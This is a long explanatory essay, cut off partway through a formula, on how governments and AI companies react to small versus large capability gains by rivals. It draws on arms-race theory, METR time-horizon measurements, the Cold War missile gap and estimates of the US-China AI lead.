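# How states and AI developers should respond to small and large capability gains by rivals

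## What the action-reaction hypotheses say

Rival states and rival companies watch one another's technical progress and decide whether to respond to each improvement. Political scientists who study arms races describe a pattern of action and reaction, in which what one side does drives the other's military or technical effort. The idea developed from the study of warships and nuclear missiles, and analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence.

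The choice depends a good deal on the size of the improvement. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a new version of its best model, and the new version does somewhat better than the old one on the usual tests of coding and mathematics, about as much better as the past year's trend would lead anyone to expect. An American official has little to decide. She updates a briefing and leaves next year's budget alone. Suppose instead that the same developer releases a model that can do what forecasters expected two years later, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The official now has to decide within weeks whether to fund an equivalent, protect the networks, restrict sales of chips, open talks or live with the gap. The routine upgrade is an incremental gain, close to what the past trend predicted. The leap is a discontinuous gain, or jump, and its size is the number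 of months or years of normal progress that arrive at once. (Size is not the same as consequence. A small gain can carry a rival over a threshold, a level at which it can do something important that it could not do before.)

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the two main competitors differ. The American economy is counting on frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, while China's makes narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products and supports open-source platforms. A gain at the frontier may therefore seem larger to the US government than to the Chinese government. Private companies build the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in China. They must consider customers and investors as well as governments, so a company may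 hurry to respond to a gain that its government ignores, or the reverse.

### Arms races, the security dilemma and matching

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) judges the competition in AI by a definition of an arms race that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, which covers almost any contest in weapons. Two or more states must raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic politics. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defense policies. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 percent growth, a little over seven at 10 percent, and about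 three at 25 percent. Other scholars use a different threshold or give no number, though most look for growth well above normal. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The security dilemma is a broader idea. Robert Jervis defined it in 1978 as the situation in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Charles Glaser, another international relations theorist, later pointed out that this is not obviously bad, since a rival that feels less secure may be easier to deter. The harm comes if the rival responds and both sides end up with the same military balance as before and less money, or with the prospect of a worse kind of war. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany's interest in chemical weapons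 came partly from fear of French work on them, and both armies suffered more without either gaining a significant advantage. States can face a security dilemma while their military budgets grow at an ordinary pace, and they can race for reasons that have little to do with fear, such as a wish to expand.

A state can react to a rival's gain by matching it, which means acquiring the same or an equivalent capability. It can also adapt defensively to reduce the harm the new capability could do, slow the rival by withholding inputs such as chips (denial), negotiate, or carry on as before. The most extreme reaction is preventive action, which means using force or sabotage now because the rival will probably be stronger later. Writers on arms races often use "reaction" for all of these, so almost any response can seem to confirm the action-reaction idea, which makes the idea hard to use.

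### From Richardson to McNamara

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson first stated the idea formally, as a pair of equations, just after the First World War. In them, each country arms faster the more it feels threatened by the other's arsenal, and more slowly the more its own population resists the burden. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, observes that Richardson never tied the equations to anything specific. Later scholars could therefore apply them to many kinds of contest, but had to add their own interpretation before they could test them. Choosing an interpretation is harder for AI, where "arms" might mean spending, chips, test scores or systems in use, and a reaction in one may not show up in another.

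Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, made the phrase "action-reaction" famous in a speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. The Soviet Union was then deploying an anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) system, built to shoot down incoming warheads, and McNamara explained why the United States had held back from building one too. According to the record of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), a heavy American system would have given the Soviets a strong motive to add enough offensive missiles to cancel the advantage. McNamara generalized the point: "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race." He had made the case against missile defenses to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, three months earlier at a summit lunch in New Jersey; the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

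McNamara expected the Soviets to answer American defenses with offensive forces rather than defenses of their own, because they would need to restore their ability to retaliate. He also thought that "realistically potential actions" were enough to trigger a reaction. This follows from his planning rule in *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) that security depends on assuming a "worst plausible case". A government that plans this way responds to what its rival might have in several years, so part of its reaction comes before the rival's gain.

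The same speech also suggests why some gains bring no response. The United States kept more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, and McNamara estimated that 400 of them, delivered on target, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Because the United States had more than five times that many, a modest improvement in Soviet defenses could worry American planners without changing what their forces could do. McNamara told Americans that they had no reason for alarm, but then announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system, ostensibly against China.

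Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, calls the speech "deeply conflicted" in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) and points to bureaucratic and domestic politics as the explanation. McNamara himself spoke of a "mad momentum" that creates pressure to buy too many of any nuclear weapon that works well, whatever the other side is doing. Gray's *The Urge to Compete* (1974) goes further, arguing that states race for many reasons at once and citing the science adviser Jerome Wiesner's remark that each superpower "is running an arms race with itself". If that is right, two rivals' budgets can rise together for years without either side reacting to the other.

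The most sustained criticism comes from Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a think-tank study written to rebut critics of American nuclear modernization. They dispute the claim that American actions were the main cause of the Cold War buildup, citing cases in which American programs drew no Soviet reaction and others in which American restraint came before a Soviet buildup. They quote Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." But they accept that the two sides' programs interacted, which is all the hypotheses below require.

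### Two hypotheses and four rivals

Under the small-gain hypothesis, decision-makers respond to a rival's incremental gain by revising their view of how threatening the rival is, and do little else in the short run. Under the rapid-gain hypothesis, they respond to a jump by moving quickly to match it. Both hypotheses need a time limit to be testable. A reasonable limit is the next regular budget for a state and the next major release for a developer. Both also need a trend line of expected progress, because "small" and "rapid" are opposites only when gains are measured against it.

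There are sensible reasons to believe each hypothesis. An on-trend gain is mostly in the plan already, and even a small reaction requires reopening the budget, moving staff and dropping other work. A jump upsets the plan and also shows that something can be done. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes the response to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the company's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach could scale, and competitors redirected their efforts to a target they now knew existed. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later. That is so quick that some of the work had probably begun before o1 appeared, so a case like this cannot show how much a jump adds to what a rival would have done anyway.

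Four other accounts of how rivals respond deserve a place beside these two.

Reactions may be proportional to the size of the gain. This hypothesis is the closest to Richardson's model, and it doesn't treat jumps as a special category. Under this hypothesis, small gains bring small reactions, which observers overlook because they are small.

Alternatively, small gains may add up unnoticed. Each improvement is too minor to report upward, and after some years a government discovers that its rival has passed it. Perceived threat is how dangerous people believe a rival to be, given its capability, its intentions and their own weak points. Under the small-gain hypothesis it rises with each gain, whereas under accumulation it stays flat and then catches up all at once. The late reaction therefore looks like a response to a sudden jump in capability that never happened.

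A very large gain may also discourage the laggard, which gives up the contest or moves its money to one it can win. But a rival that fails to match the gain may be trying as hard as it can and still be unable to. Arbel and Tokson note that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have kept their leads for decades, because those technologies require huge capital investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper.

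Finally, a very large gain may lead rivals to take preventive action. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if China or Russia saw an American project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as a threat to its existence, it might risk war to stop the project, and that this would be rational for a state that wants to keep its independence. The state might be most tempted to attack without nuclear weapons, since it could then hope to avoid full American retaliation.

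| Hypothesis | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains change perceived threat and little else | Threat assessments sharpen after an on-trend gain, while budgets and release dates stay on plan | Budgets or release dates shift within months of on-trend gains |
| Rapid gains prompt matching | A rival with no such plan starts an equivalent program soon after a jump | Rivals able to match a jump usually do nothing or respond in some other way |
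| Reactions are proportional | Twice the gain brings about twice the extra effort, at the small end too | Almost no reaction up to some size of gain, and a steep one beyond it |
| Small gains add up unnoticed | A strong, late reaction follows a run of on-trend gains with no jump among them | Threat assessments rise step by step with each gain |
| Very large gains discourage | A laggard that could still afford to compete cuts or redirects its effort | The laggard spends more on the same capability |
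| Very large gains invite preventive action | Sabotage, attacks or explicit threats against the leader's project | A laggard with the means to strike keeps to building, defending or bargaining |

Several of these hypotheses can hold at once. Laggards might usually try to match a one-year jump, but become discouraged or use force after a five-year jump. Different laggards might also respond differently, since a state with nuclear weapons has options that a start-up lacks.

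All six hypotheses are hard to test when one side reacts to a rival's gain before it happens. If a government built up last year because it foresaw a rival's small gain this year, an observer who looks only at the months after the gain will find no response and count the case as support for the small-gain hypothesis. A fair test requires knowing what the reacting side expected and when it made its plans, but governments and companies rarely publish either.

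No study appears to test the two hypotheses directly by sorting rivals' gains by size and comparing the responses. The hypotheses are assembled from a wider literature that mostly does not address size. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) restates the familiar mechanism, in which rivals feel pressure to match a new capability once a state fields or demonstrates it, but does not separate large demonstrations from small ones. Survey evidence has the same gap. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53 percent did when the question supposed that another country was working on them. The pollsters varied whether a rival acts, but not how far ahead its action would put it. Even the direction of a response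 is open in theory. *The Identification of Enemy Intentions Through Observation of Long Lead-Time Military Preparations* presents a simple model in which a state that expects a greater threat may either raise or lower its slow, long-term preparations, depending partly on how well quick preparations can replace them.

### A prediction is not yet advice

If the rapid-gain hypothesis is true, an American developer about to release a much more capable model can expect a short lead, because a Chinese equivalent will probably follow. The Chinese developer deciding how to respond learns only what others in its position have tended to do, and they may have been mistaken. According to Scharre's summary of Glaser's work, a state is sometimes right to arm even though its rival will arm in return, but sometimes it would do better to hold back or seek an agreement.

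A second mistake is to assume that because rivals react when one side builds, they will also hold back when that side holds back. Trachtenberg and colleagues report finding virtually no evidence that American restraint in nuclear weapons and missile defense led rivals to show restraint in return. Even if one doubts their reading of particular cases, the inference does not follow, so anyone who hopes to slow a competitor by slowing down first cannot rely on it.

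### Whether AI competition is an arms race

These hypotheses describe arms races, but many scholars reject the premise that there is one in AI. Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and that most spending on it does not buy weapons. He grants that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on comparable strength and entangled policies, but they do not meet the one on spending. An outside estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds broad agreement among scholars that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, but that it could include one in military applications.

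The spending figure is old, and the trend since then looks different. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which works out at about 31 percent a year, three times Wallace's threshold. This doesn't rescue the label. Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, in at least two countries at once, and a single American budget line that began at around a tenth of one percent of the total can grow very fast without telling us much. (The gap between $800 million and the earlier $5 billion also suggests how much depends on what one counts as AI.)

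Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because a race has a finish line and they see none in AI development. They see a continuing competition in which knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its rivals too. They worry about the word's effect on policy, since the White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and officials cite the race as a reason to regulate less.

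Their argument against the metaphor is good, but it doesn't refute the hypotheses. The rapid-gain hypothesis predicts that a leader's progress will pull its rivals along, as in their own example of o1 and R1. Scharre likewise replaces the arms race with a security dilemma, in which one state's move toward faster, more automated forces pushes others to automate as well. Action and reaction require two parties that watch each other and care about the gap between them, but they don't require weapons or budgets that grow by 10 percent a year.

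The critics also argue that perceived threat can rise when no capability has changed. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race helps create one, because each side reads the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests in turn. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere prospect of superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. Rivals would then be reacting to a gain that nobody has made yet, based on how large they fear it will be.

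## Measuring a rival's gain and checking that it is real

To respond to a rival's actual gain rather than a feared one, a government or company needs to find out how far above trend the gain is, whether it is real, and whether it crosses a threshold. Answering the questions in that order saves work, because there is no need to think through the consequences of a gain that turns out to be a measurement error. But even an on-trend gain can cross a threshold, so being on trend doesn't make a gain safe to ignore.

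### How far above trend is the gain?

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, describes a way to measure jumps in progress. The researchers pick a metric, fit a line to its past values, and calculate how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the latest advance. They then subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

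Because of this subtraction, AI Impacts records no jump when a technology makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend all at once. Likewise, a developer that releases nothing for a year and then releases a model one year's normal progress ahead of its last is on trend, even if newspapers call the release a leap.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) applied the method to 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen contained one of more than a hundred. But many of the trends were so irregular before the jump that a surprising new point meant little. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that also broke clearly with a well-established trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the atomic bomb and the first intercontinental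 missile. About 1.4 percent of new data points qualified, and that rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers sought out cases that people had suggested were discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies, finds 12 with what look like big jumps, and estimates that about four would pass AI Impacts' tests.

The survey covered two AI trends: image recognition, where a program called AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012, and chess programs from 1984 to 2018. Neither contained a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rival that gained two years at once would alarm any government today, and the survey would not have counted it.

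How far ahead of trend a gain appears also depends on the metric and the trend line. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar (on weak evidence). The British steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead if ships were expected to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were expected to follow the steeper curve that British warships had been following.

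### Time horizons and the months-ahead calculation

AI changes too fast for a ruler marked in decades, but the method works just as well in months. The usual metric is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR finds out how long a set of tasks, most of them in software, takes skilled people. It runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. (It usually finishes them much faster, so the horizon is not how long the model can work alone.)

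Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months as of November 2026, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. That rate turns any ratio of horizons into an amount of time:

months ahead of trend = log2(observed horizon ÷ expected horizon) × 3.6

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons, and each doubling corresponds to 3.6 months. Suppose an analyst uses the trend to predict a 10-hour horizon for a rival's next model. If the model reaches 12 hours, the ratio is 1.2, which is 0.26 of a doubling, or about one month. If it reaches 80 hours, the ratio is 8, which is three doublings, or about 11 months.

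Only the eleven-month lead is larger than the measurement error. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, which is 3.6 months at the current pace. That is more than the whole one-month lead, whereas the model with the eleven-month lead would still be seven months ahead if its true horizon were half the estimate. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, but METR still advises against caring whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

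The margins of error widen when a model can do nearly all the tasks in the set. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about a year of progress at today's pace. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks.

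Smaller technical choices matter less. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). In March, METR checked the statistical assumptions and found that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the horizons by 10 to 15 percent, which is less than a month of progress (METR, 2026).

An outdated trend line is a bigger problem. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in early 2026 that raised the pace to roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Suppose a rival's last model had a four-hour horizon 7.2 months ago and its new one has a 19-hour horizon. On the newer trend, the horizon should have doubled twice, to 16 hours, so the model is about a month ahead. On the older trend, it should have reached only about 8 hours, so the model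 is eight and a half months ahead. An official still using the older trend would therefore report an ordinary release as a jump.

Choosing a trend line takes some judgment, even when the line fits the data as well as any other. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that they match it equally well, but their forecasts differ. One has models reaching a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, and another between mid-2028 and early 2032. An analyst can mostly ignore this difference when judging next month's model, but not when judging whether a rival's three-year plan is on trend.

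### One model, several verdicts

Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on this index and other measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at which models succeed 80 percent of the time.

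Different measures of capability can still give different results for a particular model. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart in 2026, with a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 percent success, many people saw this as a break with the past. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos was not far off trend on Epoch's index. He also objected to the 50 percent standard, which makes a large difference. According to Naam, the Mythos preview's horizon was about four hours at 80 percent success.

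Mythos also shows how hard it is to tell a jump from an acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and had access to scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is AI that improves itself), notes that the scores of the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. That explanation is untenable once the unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with several trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old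 pace also fits quite well.

A rival that jumps six months ahead and then returns to its old pace stays six months ahead, but one that starts improving 1.9 times as fast as before gains almost eleven extra months every year. AI Impacts uses a sensible rule to distinguish the two cases. It treats one surprising point as a possible jump and starts a new, steeper trend after two in a row.

A developer can also beat its own trend because it is catching up. Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's public acceleration, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs also explains a good deal of it. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research and ruled out faster growth in training compute. A government should compare a rival's progress with both the rival's past trend and the best models in the world,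 because a laggard can improve greatly, even closing half its gap in a year, without advancing the frontier.

Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents completed its own research tasks. For tasks of two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. That is rapid progress, but the tasks that agents completed about half the time still took humans only a few hours, rather than a day or more. Naam calculates that the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time is more than 30 times as long when estimated from benchmarks as it is on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. Real work depends on context that a benchmark task doesn't require. Experts inside a company also work faster than METR's human testers, so the same task counts as shorter when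 its length is based on their time. A state or developer should therefore never compare a rival's benchmark score with its own record on real work.

### Is the gain real?

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). AI Impacts counts it as a jump of about 500 years of progress in the speed at which anyone could send a weapon across the Atlantic. The gain was real, but for four years American intelligence analysts badly misjudged how many of the missiles the Soviets would deploy.

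| Date of estimate | American estimate of Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
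| True number in September 1961 | 4 (6 if one counts pads at the test range) |

The analysts had good evidence that Soviet industry could build hundreds of missiles but almost none about whether it was doing so. They assumed that it was, which seemed prudent. In fact, the Soviet leadership had chosen to wait for a better missile because the R-7 was huge and slow to fuel. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the error worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Interests within the United States also mattered. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave a figure four times as high as the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy won the 1960 presidential election after campaigning on the "missile gap".

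Photographs, rather than better arguments, settled the question. American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by September 1961 they had covered enough of the likely launch sites to show that most of the supposed missiles didn't exist. A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much as the Soviets could deliver by striking first.

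AI analysts face the same temptation to count what a rival could have. They can estimate how many chips a Chinese developer owns and work out how large a model it could train, but this doesn't show that it has trained one that large. Satellite photos of a data center don't show which models are inside either.

The deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability internally and outsiders being able to see it, hides the most. METR's investigation at Anthropic covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, and the public heard of them in November. Testing from outside can't make up for this. METR's running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers public models, and METR skips some of those for lack of capacity. The lag also distorts comparisons between rivals and makes it harder for either to verify that the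 other is holding back. Suppose an American company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and five months after the release a Chinese company releases an equal one that it finished only a month earlier. The true American lead is eight months (the five between the releases, plus the American lag of four, minus the Chinese lag of one), but the release dates suggest a lead of five.

A model may also have abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that reasoning models can often do with a lot of computing time what they can't do with a little. A test that gives a rival's model little computing time can therefore miss a capability that a government could reach by using more.

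Training on the test, by contrast, inflates a gain, whether or not the developer intends it to. If a computer can grade a task automatically, a developer can also train on similar tasks, and METR concedes in its January note that it is hard to build such tests without overstating how models do in real work. Small tests are especially vulnerable, because a developer that happened to train on a few similar problems could raise its score substantially. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing conclusions about the United States and China, among other things, from just 14 of METR's task samples.

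A rival's gain may also come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reports that the US government has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an "industrial scale". The resulting model's capabilities are real, so anyone assessing the risk of misuse should count them in full. But they are poor evidence that the rival could have developed them alone or could surpass the model it copied. A state that overlooks this may expect the rival to overtake it, when the rival's progress may depend on continued access to that state's models.

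Finally, developers choose what to announce. A company that wants investors or customers has reason to publish its best results, and one that wants to keep its methods secret has reason to hold back the proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains both the claim of faster progress and a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is a good deal better than an ordinary press release. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes critics' complaint that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation, and that this makes it a weak check on the company. A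 rival government reading the assessment learns that its competitor may have doubled its pace, and gets little to test this with. (In some formal models, what developers know about each other's position also changes how many risks they take.)

### How large was the American lead in autumn 2026?

All of these distortions affect the most watched comparison in AI, between the United States and China. After his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News less than two weeks earlier quoted Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, calling the gap "narrow and fragile". In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next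 for Washington?* that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

At METR's doubling time, a 12-month lead implies a time horizon ten times as long, and an 18-month lead implies one 32 times as long. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, so if the lead were 12 to 18 months, Chinese public models would have horizons between 50 minutes and three hours. Any competent tester could see that difference. A three-week lead implies a ratio of about 1.14, which is too small for METR's method to detect. Testers could therefore use time horizons to show that Trump's figure is wrong for public models, but not to show that the lead is a few weeks rather than two months.

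The date of measurement explains part of the disagreement. The gap is smallest just after a Chinese release and widens until the next one. Chow wrote within days of new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July and ninth by mid-September. An average over several releases is more informative than a figure from either end of the cycle.

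The speakers also had interests in the matter, though these don't make the estimate wrong. Trump gave his estimate while explaining why he would not slow American development or share technology with China, and a long lead supported his case against sharing. Alibaba, which made one of the models in question, owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article discloses.

They may also have been estimating different things. A ranking of public models leaves out whatever American companies had not released, and officials may have been told about some of it. Most plausibly, Chinese public models trailed by some months on average, the gap narrowed to weeks after a strong release, and the true American lead was larger by an amount that outsiders couldn't measure. If the lead in public models had been a year or more, a Chinese model probably would not have ranked third.

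### Does the gain cross a threshold?

The R-7's 500-year jump came out of steady improvement. As Grace explains, a ballistic missile flies without power for most of its course, so it must reach a certain speed to cover a given distance. To cross the Atlantic, it has to travel at about 7,000 knots, many times faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly that far. The R-7 could therefore have been an incremental gain in range and still have produced a large jump in the record.

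Pruet and colleagues use planning to show how the same thing could happen with AI. Many military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive until one sees far enough ahead. Suppose a trap takes ten moves to close. A system that looks nine moves ahead falls into it, while one that looks ten ahead avoids it and can set such traps for an opponent that can't see them. Going from nine moves to ten therefore changes what a commander can do, but going from ten to fifteen, a gain five times as large, may change nothing if there are no deeper traps.

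The danger of a lead depends partly on whether capabilities bring their benefits gradually or suddenly. Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. If the benefits come gradually, the country that is behind has little reason to attack its rival's AI program, because an attack would do it more harm than it prevented. If a small further advance would give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may look worse than fighting. An intermediate case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. An average score across dozens of skills hides this kind of gain almost completely, because a large rise in one skill barely changes the average.

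Their paper is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of where the thresholds are, because its planning example is theoretical and OpenAI sells the technology whose strategic importance the paper describes. Their most concrete case shows how long the chain can be. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter attack only as long as nobody can find them. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, a century's worth of progress would happen by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American *Columbia*-class submarines had made its first deployment. That progress may include a sensor good enough to track them. The final improvement that made tracking possible could be tiny and would still matter more than all the earlier ones.

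The lesson from the R-7 is to choose thresholds in advance and track how close rivals are to them. A government can list the tasks that would hurt it most, such as breaking into its power grid without human help, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. Suppose one task takes 40 hours and the rival's best model has a 10-hour horizon. The model is two doublings from that threshold, or about seven months if the trend holds, so the government can start preparing before any jump appears.

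The threshold depends on how reliable the model must be for a given task. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. An attacker who can retry needs a much lower rate. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed about 97 percent of the time. A rival's model may therefore be good enough to break into networks well before it is good enough to run a power station.

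A rival may also have a capability without being able to use it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. Computing power matters too, since a rival might cross a threshold by running an existing model on many more chips. The paper suggests tracking how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computing in an emergency. Both may be easier to estimate from outside than the quality of an unreleased model.

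### Common errors and their signs

Most mistakes in assessing a rival leave signs that an analyst can check for before the estimate reaches decision-makers.

| Error | How to notice it |
|---|---|
| Treating noise as a gain | The old and new error ranges overlap heavily, and the lead vanishes on a second set of tasks |
| Treating an acceleration as a jump | The next two models are also ahead of the old trend, each by more than the last |
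| Treating a long pause as a jump | The gain falls back to trend after subtracting the time since the last release |
| Treating catching up as taking the lead | The rival's own curve steepens while the world's best score stays on course |
| Counting what a rival could have | The estimate rests on budgets, factories or chips, and nobody has seen the thing itself |
| Believing scores from a familiar test | Results drop on freshly written or private tasks of the same difficulty |
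| Taking a copy for independent strength | Progress stalls near the level of the copied model, or when access to it ends |
| Believing a chosen announcement | The developer gives a headline figure without the failures, the settings or a comparison on equal terms |
| Judging importance by size | Nobody can name a task that the rival can do now and couldn't do before |

Overcorrection is harder to catch because it feels like learning from a mistake. After the missile gap, American officials grew wary of high estimates. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that during the 1960s the Pentagon had mostly forecast fewer missiles than the Soviets went on to deploy. A run of errors in the same direction is a sign of overcorrection, but analysts will see it only if they write down each forecast and check it when the date arrives.

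## What formal models predict after small and large gains

Once a government has measured a rival's gain, it needs to predict what each side will do next. Formal models help because they make explicit who reacts to what, and how strongly. Anyone can then check which assumptions lead states to ignore a small gain and match a large one.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson described two countries, X and Y, whose arms levels are x and y:

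dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the speed at which X's stock of arms grows. The term ky represents X building faster the more arms Y has, and k sets how strongly X reacts. The term ax is the burden of the arms X already has, which slows its growth, and a sets how heavily that burden weighs. The constant g covers whatever would make X arm even if Y had nothing, such as old grievances or ambitions, and is negative if X feels goodwill toward Y. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for Y.

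The two countries' arms settle at a steady level if ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose Y adds one unit of arms. X eventually adds k/a units in reply, Y answers each of those with l/b units, and so on. Each full round multiplies the previous increase by kl/(ab), so the increases shrink toward zero if this ratio is less than 1 and keep growing if it is more than 1.

The steady levels are:

x = (kh + bg) ÷ (ab − kl)

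y = (lg + ah) ÷ (ab − kl)

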